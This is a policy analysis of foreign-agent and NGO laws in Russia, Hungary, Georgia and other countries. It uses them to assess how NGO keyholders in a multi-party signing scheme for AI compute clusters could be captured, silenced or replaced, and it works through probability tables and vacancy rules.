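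Russia could not dissolve a Geneva-based NGO that held a key, but it could declare the NGO undesirable. The NGO's Russian employees would have to resign or leave Russia, and a former partner could face questions about work that was legal at the time. A Russian cluster operator that needed the NGO's signature every week might break the law each time it asked for one. The operator would have to risk prosecution or let its chips stop, which would give the government an excuse to leave the scheme.

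### Closures, and the end of Memorial

Within three years, by July 2015, at least 20 NGOs had stopped some or all of their work because of the law, according to the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. Russian courts had found that the authorities applied the law correctly in at least 121 decisions and sided with the NGOs in at least 28.

At least eight of the NGOs that brought the *Ecodefence* case closed themselves down. The Committee against Torture did so because it could not pay fines of 600,000 roubles for banners and web pages that lacked the foreign-agent label. ADC Memorial and Coming Out, an LGBT group, closed before the ministry could list them. The Moscow Helsinki Group stayed off the register by refusing foreign money, but it cut staff, cancelled its annual training courses and reduced its monitoring in the regions. By the Russian government's count, at least 16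 of the applicants had come off the register, but an NGO can come off by liquidating or by going a year without foreign funding or political activity.

The government told the court that the groups that closed had been unwilling to adapt. It pointed out that state support for NGOs had grown from 1 billion roubles in 2011 to 7 billion in 2017, and that two of the applicants had won presidential grants. However, Russian researchers who studied the grants from 2013 to 2015 found that the largest recipients included the Orthodox Church, Kremlin-aligned youth groups and a bikers' club that President Putin supported. An NGO that gave up foreign money to avoid the label had to seek money from the state it was supposed to watch. The court called this a "false alternative" and said money from varied sources may make NGOs more independent.

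International Memorial and its sister organisation, the Memorial Human Rights Centre, were among the oldest human rights NGOs in Russia, and both received the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize. Russian courts fined International Memorial 4.5 million roubles in 20 cases and the Human Rights Centre 1.6 million in eight, all for missing foreign-agent notices. On 28 and 29 December 2021, courts in Moscow ordered both to dissolve. The European Court of Human Rights asked Russia to wait for its ruling before dissolving them, but Russia's Supreme Court refused, and on 5 April 2022 officials removed International Memorial from the register of legal entities.

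The reasons were minor compared with the penalty. The European Court of Human Rights found that the case rested mainly on web pages left unmarked before the law formally required a notice, and on one unstamped book at a book fair. The Russian government had earlier assured the court that the law did not provide for closing an organisation that failed to register. This was accurate, but it didn't help the two Memorial organisations, because the ministry had already put them on the register and they lost their cases over missing notices.

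The register then grew from 336 names to more than 700 by the end of 2023, during roughly the first two years of the full-scale war against Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch. The International Press Institute's *Foreign agent laws are becoming the scourge of media freedom across Europe* (2026) counts at least 355 media outlets and journalists among those Russia has listed. These figures don't measure how many organisations the law has silenced, because they leave out groups that closed or changed their work to avoid a listing.

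### The comparison with the American law

The Russian government mainly defended its law by saying it was modelled on the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. It argued that "agent" simply means someone who carries out tasks for another, that the public has a right to know which political voices have foreign funding, and that other countries also demand reports and impose fines.

The American law uses the same phrase and defines it broadly. It covers anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, so a request can be enough. The principal can be a private person abroad as well as a government. But the agent must also do political or similar work for the principal or in its interests. The League of Voters Foundation would not have had to register under this definition over its €3, because no foreigner had asked it to do anything.

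The Russian law treated foreign money as proof of foreign control. The European Court of Human Rights found that NGOs could not rebut this presumption, because evidence that they made their own decisions was legally irrelevant. The law also has consequences that don't follow from the aim of transparency, such as the ban on teaching and the loss of state grants. Human Rights Watch accepts that the American law is much narrower, but warns that such laws can still stigmatise legitimate groups and that authoritarian governments cite them to justify their own.

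The claim that "agent" is a neutral word was also weak. Other countries' representatives at the Strasbourg court are called Agents, but Russia had objected so strongly to the title that the court agreed not to use it for the Russian representative. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Russians described foreign agents as traitors who spread lies about the country for money from unfriendly states.

The court accepted that making NGO funding more transparent can be a legitimate aim, and that states may have reason to regulate foreign involvement in elections. But it ruled against Russia in *Ecodefence*, partly because NGOs could not tell in advance what would count as political activity or foreign funding. It also found the new status unnecessary, because since 2006 all Russian NGOs had been required to report their foreign income every year and publish the report, and the government could not identify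 anything wrong with that system.

The court went further in *Kobaliya*. Its own summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), says the legislation was meant to punish and intimidate. Russia had stopped filing arguments in newly notified cases after March 2022, so the judges never heard a defence of the 2022 law, and they chose not to rule separately on whether its terms were clear enough. The judgment is strongest as evidence of what officials did up to September 2022.

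Neither ruling changed anything for the organisations in Russia. The earliest complaint in *Ecodefence* was filed in 2013, and the judgment came on 14 June 2022, about ten weeks after officials had struck off International Memorial. Russia has said it will pay compensation only for judgments from before 15 March 2022, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. A keyholder scheme that relied on international courts to protect its NGOs would have needed those courts to act within days.

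### What an NGO in exile keeps and loses

An organisation that moves abroad can keep its name, its reputation and any staff who get out. It can register in another country and accept foreign grants without filing reports in Moscow. Russia applied its foreign-agent law to The Insider and iStories, investigative outlets registered in Latvia, and the Latvian government intervened in their support at the European Court of Human Rights.

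An organisation that moves abroad loses whatever it can't take with it. When Russia dissolved International Memorial, the authorities seized its office and its bank account in Moscow. A signing device in that office would presumably have been seized too, so a keyholder at risk would need a second device abroad before any trouble began. It would also lose much of its contact with people in Russia, since anyone who helps it there may face inspection or prosecution. Volunteers and small donors would be the first to drop out, which is a problem for an NGO whose accreditation depends on its members.

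These losses would matter more for some keyholders than for others. An NGO that signs individual training runs needs access to the data centre and its staff, which it could hardly get from Riga if the staff were afraid to talk to it. An NGO that signs a weekly permit for all clusters needs a working device and reliable news, and it can get both abroad.

A scheme could still lose such a keyholder if its rules give the seat to a particular legal entity. The seat would become vacant when the home state strikes that entity off, even if the same people register a new one in Berlin a week later. The rules could avoid this by naming a successor organisation in another country in advance. That country could then put pressure on the NGO too, by threatening not to renew the signatories' residence permits.

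## Hungary, Georgia and the spread of foreign-agent laws

Russia spent a decade making its law harsher. Hungary, an EU member, passed a milder law against foreign-funded organisations in 2017 and repealed it in 2021 after losing in court. It set up an office to expose foreign influence in 2023 and abolished it in 2026 after a change of government. Georgia had no such law until 2024 and now threatens people with prison for accepting a foreign grant without permission. An NGO with the same donors and staff throughout could have been in good standing, under investigation or unable to pay its rent, depending on the country and the year.

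### Hungary's first law and its repeal

Hungary's 2017 law applied to associations and foundations that received more than 7.2 million forints (then about €23,000) a year from abroad. They had to register as an "organisation supported from abroad", put that description on their publications and report their larger foreign donors. Those that refused risked fines and eventually dissolution. The law exempted sports clubs and religious bodies.

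Unlike the original Russian law, the Hungarian law applied to organisations whether or not they were politically active. Its threshold was a fixed amount of foreign funding, 7.2 million forints, rather than a share of income. That might be a village group's whole budget but less than 1 per cent of the income of a charity that raised a billion, yet both had to describe themselves in the same way. A gatekeeper who consulted the register would have learned that an organisation had some foreign income, but not whether it could manage without it.

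The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union over the law. In June 2020, in case C-78/18, the court ruled that the law restricted the free movement of capital and violated the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of association. It accepted that making associations' finances more transparent can be a legitimate aim, but found that Hungary had treated foreign money as suspect in itself and had imposed the same duties on every organisation above the threshold, whether or not it had any real influence on public life.

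Hungary repealed the law in 2021, after the Commission began a follow-up procedure that could have led to financial penalties. Under its replacement, the State Audit Office was to report on larger NGOs regardless of where their money came from. Four years passed between the law's adoption and its repeal, and for three of them an NGO that had refused to register did not know whether it would win. EUobserver's opinion piece *The EU Commission has blinked first* argues that the fear remained after the judgments against this law and a second one aimed at NGOs.

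### An office that could investigate and publish

Hungary's next attempt had no register. The Protection of National Sovereignty Act of 12 December 2023 (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026) created a Sovereignty Protection Office to identify people and organisations whose activities in the interest of foreign states or actors might influence voters or democratic processes. The office could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish its findings. No court could review these investigations, according to *Advocate General Kokott* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The secret services had to help the office (Euronews, 2024), but it could not fine anyone or shut down any organisation.

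Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office mostly published studies. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Hungary’s government moves to abolish Orban-era Sovereignty Protection Office*, these studies followed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's line on Ukraine, migration and the EU, and often accused opposition politicians, journalists, NGOs and academics of serving foreign interests. The targets included the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative outlet Átlátszó.

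Telex's *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026) reports that a favourite method of the office was to take grants that news outlets had already disclosed and present them as scandalous discoveries. Telex is hardly neutral, since it counts itself among the outlets the office slandered. But it reports that the minister who ran the prime minister's office under Orbán admitted several times that he hadn't read the studies. If ministers didn't read them, the likelier audience was the public and anyone thinking of advertising with, giving to or talking to the organisations concerned.

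The targets of these studies had nothing to appeal against, so they could not win a judgment to show a gatekeeper, as an organisation that had been fined could. Someone vetting Transparency International Hungary for a keyholder seat in 2025 would have found an official publication accusing it of serving foreign interests, and no ruling either way.

The power to demand information would also have worried AI companies, because a state office could have ordered a keyholder that signs individual training runs to hand over confidential details of those runs. Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the EU court's judges, thought it unclear whether the office had to respect lawyer-client confidentiality.

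### The blacklist bill and the 2026 election

In May 2025, a member of Orbán's party, Fidesz, introduced a bill that would have let the Sovereignty Protection Office propose organisations for a government blacklist. Listed organisations would have needed permission to receive foreign money, and could have been fined 25 times any amount they took without it. Some would probably have had to close.

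The bill never reached a final vote. Reuters links its withdrawal to mass protests, but Telex points out that the government never explained why it disappeared from parliament's agenda that June. Orbán and other leading figures promised several times that they would still pass it. The protests may have stopped the bill or only delayed it, and Hungarian NGOs had to plan for both possibilities.

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. The office published no studies after 10 April. Tisza submitted a bill to abolish the office on 2 June, and on 15 June parliament removed the constitutional clause that had established it.

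Parliament passed the bill on 30 June by 135 votes to 44, with six abstentions. The Fidesz alliance voted against, and the far-right Mi Hazánk, which had helped pass the 2023 Act, abstained. The Ministry of Justice received the office's assets but not its functions, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). The president signed the law and the official gazette published it the same night, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (2026). It took effect 15 days later, about three months after the election.

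The majority that abolished the office this quickly could also create a new one. On 13 July the same parliament amended the constitution again to remove the president who had signed the law and to end the terms of four constitutional judges. There are respectable arguments for both changes, given how Fidesz had filled such posts. But writing the office into the constitution protected it for only two months after Fidesz lost power. A later majority could remove any NGO protections this one adopts just as easily.

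### What became of the court case

The Commission had brought its case against the 2023 Act, C-829/24, on 4 December 2024, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 4 December 2024* (2025). Hungary argued that it alone was responsible for protecting its sovereignty, national identity and security. In her opinion of 12 February 2026, Kokott disagreed and advised the judges to find that Hungary had broken EU law in several respects. She considered it legitimate to act against lobbying and disinformation on behalf of foreign states, but found some of the office's powers disproportionate to that aim. She also thought the threat of an accusatory report could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves.

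Her opinion does not bind the judges. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) notes that they had not ruled by the time parliament voted to abolish the office, and Wahl's chronology lists neither a judgment nor a withdrawal of the case up to mid-August. Abolition does not necessarily end such a case. On 15 October 2026 the same court ruled against a Hungarian decree on releasing convicted people-smugglers, even though Hungary had repealed it in August 2025, according to 444's *Uniós jogot sértett Magyarország az embercsempészek szabadon engedésével* (2026).

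A judgment would still matter to other EU governments that might copy the Act, but it would come too late to help the office's targets. The office operated for almost two and a half years and closed because voters changed the government. An NGO keyholder under similar pressure could not have counted on an election or a court to protect its seat in time.

### Georgia's registers, and who joined them

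Georgia's ruling party also withdrew its first bill after protests, in March 2023, but reintroduced and passed it a year later. The Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence covers NGOs and media that get more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad. They must register as organisations "serving the interests of a foreign power", file detailed yearly accounts and hand over whatever records the Justice Ministry demands. The fine for refusing is 25,000 lari a year, about $9,330.

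Most of what follows comes from Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for the repeal of these laws. It interviewed 15 Georgian activists, lawyers and NGO leaders, and obtained some of its figures from the government.

By January 2026, 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active non-commercial organisations had registered. Three of the 136 organisations that had jointly complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the law had registered. Many objected to the label itself, and a disability rights group refused because the ministry wanted medical data about the people it helped. As of February 2026, the authorities had not fined anyone for refusing, although they can register an organisation against its will.

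In April 2025 Georgia's parliament added a Foreign Agents Registration Act, which takes its name and much of its wording from the American law. According to its explanatory note, the 2024 law had failed because most foreign-funded groups would not register. The new Act applies to anyone who acts under the direction, request, control or financing of a foreign principal to advance that principal's interests. Covered activities can include informing international partners about the state of Georgian democracy. Agents must label their materials and report every six months, and violations can bring up to five years in prison.

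Only 12 agents had registered by the end of 2025. That summer, at least seven organisations received letters asking why they had not registered and warning of criminal liability. Five of them said they replied with detailed legal arguments and heard nothing back. They could not have given a reliable answer to a gatekeeper's form that asked whether the law required them to register.

### Permission to accept a grant

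Georgia's grants law has probably done more harm than the registers. Since April 2025 foreign donors have needed the government's approval before giving a grant, and a decree ties approval to the government's programme and "the state's interests". In June 2025 parliament widened the definition of "grant" to include some technical and expert help. In March 2026 it added prison sentences of up to six years, applied the rules retroactively and extended them to organisations registered abroad whose work substantially relates to Georgia.

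The government's own figures appear moderate. Between April 2025 and June 2026 it received 222 applications, approved 177 (80 per cent) and rejected ten (less than 5 per cent).

| | Applications | Value (million lari) | Average (million lari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 177 | just over 60 | about 0.34 |
| Under review | 35 | 44.2 | 1.26 |
| Rejected | 10 | under 5 | under 0.5 |
| Total | 222 | about 109 | 0.49 |

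The undecided applications account for 40 per cent of the money, and on average they are more than three times as large as the approved ones. This may only be because officials take longer over large grants. But an NGO cannot spend money that is under review, and a government does not have to defend a refusal if it leaves the application undecided.

The approval rate also doesn't show how independent groups fare, because donors who expect a refusal are unlikely to apply. After the law passed, many donors stopped funding Georgian groups directly. The rejected projects included a plan, backed by the British embassy, for four groups to monitor the 2025 local elections. Georgia's prime minister told an expert appointed by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that the government approves grants without "political content".

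This law also makes the usual measures of financial dependence misleading. Suppose a Georgian NGO gets a fifth of its income from each of five foreign donors. Its largest share is 20 per cent and its concentration (the sum of the squared shares) is 0.2, which looks healthy. But all five grants need the government's approval, which gives the government as much leverage as a sole donor even though it contributes no money. A gatekeeper should therefore treat the grants as coming from a single funder, which raises the largest share to 100 per cent and the concentration to 1.

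As in Russia, training and a signing device from abroad could count as foreign support. The Georgian government could then decide whether a keyholder received its device, and could prosecute the keyholder's staff if they accepted one without permission.

### Frozen accounts and closures

In 2025 the Georgian authorities froze the bank accounts of 12 organisations during a criminal investigation into alleged sabotage at protests against the foreign influence law. The authorities objected that some of the groups had paid protesters' fines. A representative of one group said that a judge had cited 30 gas masks and some goggles and flags, which the group had bought to protect its staff at the protests. By July 2026 the authorities had not charged any NGO or its representatives in this investigation.

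One of the organisations had enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not use it after the freeze. The day before, it would have seemed able to operate for a long time without its largest funder. A gatekeeper therefore has to check where an NGO keeps its reserves as well as how large they are. Keeping some of them abroad would help, although Georgia might treat each payment into the country from a foreign trust as a foreign grant.

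There was also less formal pressure on NGOs, such as when a foundation in the Kakheti region that had criticised the foreign agents law lost its lease on a municipal building, which ended programmes for about 1,000 people a year. Amendments of April 2025 abolished some procedures that required the government to consult NGOs. According to their explanatory note, involving civic groups in public decisions hinders "the effective functioning of the state". A keyholder seat would involve an NGO in public decisions much more deeply than consultation does.

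In April 2026 the security service questioned Ucha Nanuashvili, a former public defender who now runs an NGO, because he had given information about human rights to the OSCE's expert. Officials made him sign an agreement not to discuss the details publicly. If he had held a key, the other keyholders might not have learned what the security service had asked of him before he next signed with it.

Of 114 Georgian community organisations active in 2024, 37 were still operating in 2025. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, one of the country's main providers of legal help, suspended free legal aid. In a survey of 100 civil society representatives, 96 per cent of their organisations reported acute financial trouble. The laws probably don't explain all of this, because the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes in the same months. But organisations that had lost American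 grants also found it much harder to replace them with European ones.

Very few of these groups closed because a court ordered them to. A gatekeeper that disqualified NGOs only after a conviction would have found nearly all of them eligible, including many that could no longer pay anyone to sign.

### Other countries, and Ethiopia's 10 per cent rule

Similar laws have appeared on several continents, but they differ a good deal in what they do.

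- Nicaragua passed a foreign-agents law in 2020 that bars registered agents from public office. The government has since closed thousands of organisations, about 1,500 of them on a single day in August 2024.
- Kyrgyzstan adopted a law in 2024 that closely follows the Russian one and labels politically active NGOs with foreign money "foreign representatives". The Open Society Foundations, the grantmaker that George Soros founded, closed its Kyrgyz foundation in response.
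- El Salvador's law of May 2025 puts a 30 per cent tax on foreign funding for those it covers. The human rights group Cristosal moved its staff abroad two months later.
- Zimbabwe's 2025 law on private voluntary organisations relies on registration and bans them from supporting or opposing political parties.
- Slovakia's government dropped a proposed label for foreign-funded groups, and in 2025 parliament passed a law requiring NGOs to report their donors.

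In Uganda, a 2026 bill has prompted comparisons with the Russian law.

Ethiopia tried a numerical limit before any of these. Under a 2009 law, an organisation that got more than 10 per cent of its income from abroad could not work on human rights, democracy, gender equality and several other subjects, though it could still run clinics or dig wells. The limit was severe for groups with few local donors. A human rights group that raised 9 million birr abroad and 1 million in Ethiopia could keep only about 111,000 birr of the foreign money, which would cut its budget by 89 per cent.

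Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015) studied what happened to Ethiopian NGOs afterwards in *Who Survived?*. The law did remove some shams, as most "briefcase" NGOs, which existed largely on paper to collect grants, disappeared, but so did most local human rights groups. The survivors had usually rebranded or moved their work out of the forbidden areas.

Gatekeepers choosing a keyholder favour a long, unbroken record, but after a crackdown the organisations with such a record are mostly those that changed their work when the state demanded it. Adapting was sensible and helped the people who depended on them, but it gives no reason to expect that these organisations would refuse if the state demanded their signature. A group that closed in 2010 and reopened in 2019 might make a better keyholder, even though its application would be weaker.

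Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, the year after a new prime minister took office, and removed the limit. But in late 2024 the regulator suspended several rights groups, including the Ethiopian Human Rights Council, whose accounts the previous regulator had frozen under the 2009 law.

### The case for disclosure

Defenders of these laws reasonably argue that voters should know who pays for political work. Voters can discount a message about gas prices paid for by a gas-exporting government only if they know who paid, and foreign governments do buy influence through organisations that look local. The head of Georgia's Anti-Corruption Bureau accused wealthy NGOs of "hiding behind good deeds" to avoid transparency. A keyholder scheme that relied on NGOs would need the same information about them, so it would be odd for its designers to complain when governments asked for it.

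Péter Márki-Zay, the Hungarian opposition's candidate for prime minister in 2022, disclosed that his campaign had received money from abroad, and Fidesz made this its main argument for the sovereignty law. The Commission objected to treating journalists and charities that were not standing for election with similar suspicion, but not to rules against foreign financing of parties and candidates.

The Commission also proposed disclosure rules of its own on 12 December 2023, the day Hungary's parliament passed the sovereignty law. The proposed directive would require anyone who lobbies or campaigns on behalf of a government outside the EU to register, and to state which government, how much it pays and what it wants. A general grant that isn't tied to lobbying would not require registration. National authorities independent of government would supervise the register and could fine an organisation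 up to 1 per cent of its annual budget.

More than 200 NGOs opposed the proposal before the Commission published it, fearing that any EU register of foreign influence would help governments with worse intentions justify their own. The worry was fair, since such governments already cite the American law. But the objection would apply to almost any disclosure rule, however careful, and accepting it would leave voters and gatekeepers with no reliable way to find out which groups a foreign state pays. It seems better to have a good rule and explain exactly how the bad ones differ from it.

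### Four questions to ask about a register

Disclosure laws and disqualification laws are hard to tell apart by their titles, and both may begin with a list. A gatekeeper can distinguish them by checking whom the rule covers, who applies the label, what consequences the label has and who reviews it.

A disclosure rule covers work that an organisation does under a foreign funder's contract or instructions. The organisation declares the facts itself, and an authority that doesn't answer to ministers checks them. The main consequence is publication, and a court that sometimes rules against the government can correct mistakes. On paper, the Commission's proposal does fairly well on these four criteria. The Hungarian and Georgian laws do much worse.

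| | Hungary, 2017 law | Hungary, 2023 Act | Georgia, 2025 agents' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Associations and foundations above a fixed sum from abroad | Anyone suspected of influencing democratic processes in a foreign interest | Anyone with foreign direction or financing who advances the funder's interests |
| Who applies the label? | The organisation, or a court if it refuses | An office whose head the government chose | The organisation, or a state body without its consent |
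| What follows? | Label on publications, donor reports, then fines or dissolution | Hostile reports and files passed to other authorities | Label, six-monthly reports, orders to stop work, prison |
| Who reviews it? | Hungarian courts, and in the end the EU court | Nobody, as far as the investigations go | Georgian courts |

Hungary's 2017 law does tolerably well on who applies the label and who reviews it, but fails mainly on coverage, because receiving foreign money was enough to be labelled. The 2023 Act was dangerous because the office chose its own targets and no court could check its investigations. A gatekeeper who looked only at penalties would have considered the Act harmless, since its formal consequences were the mildest of the three.

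The Georgian law does badly on every question except perhaps review, since courts at least exist. Dozens of organisations went to court over the authorities' demands for information under the grants law, and all of them lost. Every demand may have been lawful, but a court that never rules against the government doesn't help a gatekeeper tell a fair label from an unfair one.

### How much weight a label deserves

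A home state's foreign-agent label is weak evidence that an NGO depends on foreigners, and Georgia illustrates one reason. Only three of the 136 organisations that complained to Strasbourg registered under the 2024 law, so being on the register mostly reflects a willingness to comply. An NGO that took foreign money and followed its own government's wishes would have had little reason not to register. Some independent groups also registered, and the director of one called the decision nightmarish. A gatekeeper who excluded every registered organisation would have rejected those groups and admitted more than a hundred that had refused to register.

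The Hungarian case shows that a label can depend on who won the last election. A keyholder scheme that followed the Hungarian state's view of Transparency International Hungary would have had a reason to doubt the group under the 2023 Act and none after July 2026, even if the group's accounts had not changed.

An official register can still contain good evidence. If it includes a contract in which a foreign ministry pays an NGO to lobby, the contract counts heavily against the NGO, whoever keeps the register. A gatekeeper could ignore the label and read the file behind it. If the file shows only that money arrived from abroad, the gatekeeper should use the ordinary measures of financial dependence and apply them to domestic donors too.

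A former label also doesn't prove that an organisation is independent now. Organisations that Orbán's office attacked may now be on good terms with Magyar's government, receive grants from it and agree with most of what it does. They stood up to the previous government, but before giving one of them a key, a gatekeeper would need some evidence that it could also refuse the current one.

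## Removing and replacing a keyholder, and what it does to the threshold

A keyholder may later have to close, as many NGOs in Russia and Georgia did, or may be captured without any outward change. The effect depends on how many other keyholders close or are captured, and on the vacancy rule, which determines what happens to a seat and to the threshold when a keyholder is gone.

### How single captures add up

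Suppose five NGOs hold keys and any three must sign before a cluster may run. Assume that each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The 10 per cent is invented, and the arithmetic here and below is original, not taken from a source. With p = 0.1:

P(three or more captured) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four NGOs out of five. The result is about a 1 in 117 chance, although each NGO is fairly risky.

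Suppose all five NGOs depend on one funder, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody captures that funder. All five would then be captured together, so the chance of losing control is also 10 per cent, about twelve times higher than if each NGO faced an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. The real gap is probably wider, because three NGOs captured separately may obey different outsiders who don't want the same thing.

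| NGOs that share one funder | Chance that three or more are captured |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0086 |
| Two | 0.028 |
| Three | 0.1 |
| All five | 0.1 |

Three NGOs with a common funder are as dangerous as five, because three signatures are enough. Every NGO in the table has the same 10 per cent risk, so a gatekeeper who examined the candidates one at a time would see no difference between the rows.

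Weaker links between keyholders also raise the risk. Suppose the five have separate funders but the same home state, and 2 percentage points of each one's 10 per cent risk come from a crackdown that would hit all five. The chance of losing three or more is then about 0.025, nearly three times what it would be if the risks were independent. A gatekeeper therefore has to vet the panel as a whole as well as each member, by listing every funder and home state and rejecting any candidate who would give one of them a third seat. Limiting each funder and home state to one seat would be safer, since even two shared seats more than triple the risk.

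The location of the signing devices belongs on the same list. The 14 outsiders who help activate the internet's root key come from 13 countries, according to IANA. But ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires each of them to keep their activation credentials in a deposit box inside the operator's safe room. Both of the operator's facilities are in the United States, so a single government could seize every credential.

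The practice statement is also a rare published attempt at this kind of calculation. It assumes that 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest, and puts the chance of finding the necessary group willing to collude at less than one in a million. Only part of that protection comes from the outsiders. Three of the seven at each site must take part, and at 5 per cent the chance that three or more of them are dishonest is about one in 266. The rest of the protection comes from people in other roles who open the room and the safes. ICANN's binomial formula treats each person's honesty as independent, which is doubtful for colleagues who share an employer.

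### Collusion against absence

A higher threshold makes capture harder but blocking easier. If each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being silenced, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Signatures needed | Enough captured to switch on a cluster | Enough silenced to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
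| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |

Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, recommended setting the numbers this way at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). He thought a decade of ceremonies had produced some data on keyholder absence but none on collusion. He had once done the calculation for a simple scheme and found that the protection people might want would take "enormously bigger" numbers of keyholders. Such numbers would be hard to reach with NGOs, because qualified candidates with no funder or home state in common will be scarce.

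### Three rules for an empty seat

With the same panel of five and threshold of three, a government may want its own clusters to run regardless of what the panel's critics think. It can get critics removed, for example by having them struck off the register. The table shows how many it must remove before the NGOs friendly to it can reach the threshold on their own.

| Friendly NGOs at the start | Threshold stays at three | Threshold falls to a majority of those left | Government appoints the replacements |
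|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Never | 2 | 1 |
| One | Never | 4 | 2 |
| None | Never | Never | 3 |

If the threshold stays at three, removing keyholders never gives the government control, but it does make the system easier to block. After two removals, the remaining three must all sign, so any one of them, including a captured one, has a veto. The chance that unresponsive keyholders stop every cluster rises from 0.0086 to 0.271. After a third removal, no cluster can run.

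The root key's operator has had to work with a fixed threshold after losing a keyholder. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven shares that unlock the backup key, died in April 2021. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, told ICANN's workshop that nobody knew where Kaminsky kept his share, because keyholders were supposed to keep the location secret. Staff found the family through press interviews, waited months for probate, and got the share back after the family had a bank deposit box in New York drilled open. Until then, by Davies's count, the scheme needed four of the six remaining shares. (The current practice statement says five of seven, which would leave one share to spare instead of two.) Issuing a new set of shares meant bringing all seven holders together, which the pandemic made impractical. Recovering the share took about half a year, even with a cooperative family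 and working courts.

Lowering the threshold to a majority of the sitting keyholders avoids the standstill, but it rewards a government for removing people. On a panel of five, one removal leaves the threshold at three, because a majority of four is still three. A second removal lowers it to two. A government with two allies on the panel then needs no new ones, because those two can sign without the remaining critic. A minimum threshold of two would not prevent this, because the two allies would meet it.

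When the government fills vacancies itself, each removal lets it replace a critic with an ally. Three removals give it control if it starts with no allies among the keyholders, and one is enough if it already has two. Such a rule might look harmless in a domestic law, where ministers appoint people to many boards.

A government that wants to stop other countries' clusters has an easier job. If two of the five NGOs are friendly to it, it needs to remove only one critic, whichever rule applies. The two friendly NGOs then refuse to sign, and the remaining two cannot provide the three required signatures.

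### When all three must sign every week

A system like the weekly permit in *d/acc* needs approval from all three keyholders, so nobody can seize it by removing one and keeping the other two. But preventing any one of them from approving stops every chip within a week.

Accidents alone could stop a system that needs all three keyholders to sign every week. Suppose each keyholder misses one week in a hundred because of illness, a broken device or a lost password. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is then about 79 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶), compared with about 1.5 per cent under a 2-of-3 rule. Even if each keyholder missed only one week in a thousand, a 3-of-3 system would stop in about one year out of seven.

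Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss giving several parties the power to shut down a shared AI system. They warn that if the parties use it too often, they will "render the system useless and hence not worth sharing". Cluster owners could instead lobby for the lock's removal. Every stoppage would strengthen their case, whether it came from a principled refusal or a technical failure such as a flat battery.

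A vacancy would also create pressure to fill the seat with anyone willing to sign. Hospitals and banks would want their services back that day, and the other two keyholders would have little time to examine a candidate's accounts. The government that detained the staff could then offer a replacement and take credit for restoring the service.

One advantage of slow replacement is that it gives governments that depend on the clusters a reason to leave the NGO alone, since silencing it would shut down their own clusters. That protection disappears if a compliant substitute can sign the next day. Slow replacement also doesn't deter a government with few clusters, which could halt its rivals' clusters by raiding one office.

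The root key's operator puts keeping the system running first. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film the event, drill open the deposit boxes and sign without the officers if they can't attend and time is short. That suits the root key, because the officers are there to prevent secret misuse and a lapse in signing would break name lookups for anyone who checks the signatures. But it also prevents the officers from stopping a signing by staying away. Under the same procedure in an AI scheme, the operator could treat any refusal as an absence and proceed without the keyholders.

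A time buffer would relieve some of the pressure. ICANN says that if the root key were lost, signatures already issued would keep the system running for at least 33 days. An AI scheme could likewise issue permits a month ahead, but then an emergency stop would take a month to work, which defeats the purpose of a weekly permit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which chip owners save up licences and go on computing after regulators stop approving new ones. The proposed remedy is to make owners prove they have used their old licences before they get more.

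A better design would keep weekly permits and let the two remaining keyholders sign a temporary permit, valid for perhaps four weeks, only when the third seat is formally vacant. A signed refusal would never count as a vacancy. A government could still gain four weeks of computing by detaining the third keyholder's people, if both other keyholders agreed to sign. Limiting temporary permits to one a year would stop it from repeating this within the year.

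### Re-vetting and the grounds for removal

Any removal procedure has to handle two opposite cases. In one, an NGO has refused to sign and its home government wants it removed. In the other, an NGO has begun taking instructions without anyone outside knowing.

Regular re-vetting is meant to catch an NGO that has been captured. ICANN repeats background checks on people in trusted roles at least every five years. If checks came every five years, a keyholder captured at a random moment would keep signing for two and a half years on average before the next one, or about 130 weekly permits. Yearly checks would cut that to 26.

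Frequent checks also keep the risk from building up. If each NGO has a 2 per cent chance of capture every year, then after five years without a check that chance is almost 10 per cent, and the chance that at least three of the five have been captured is about 0.76 per cent. Yearly checks that caught every case would cut the latter roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.008 per cent, but no known test catches every case. If all five share a funder, yearly checks reduce the risk only about fivefold, from 9.6 to 2 per cent, so they are no substitute for separate funding.

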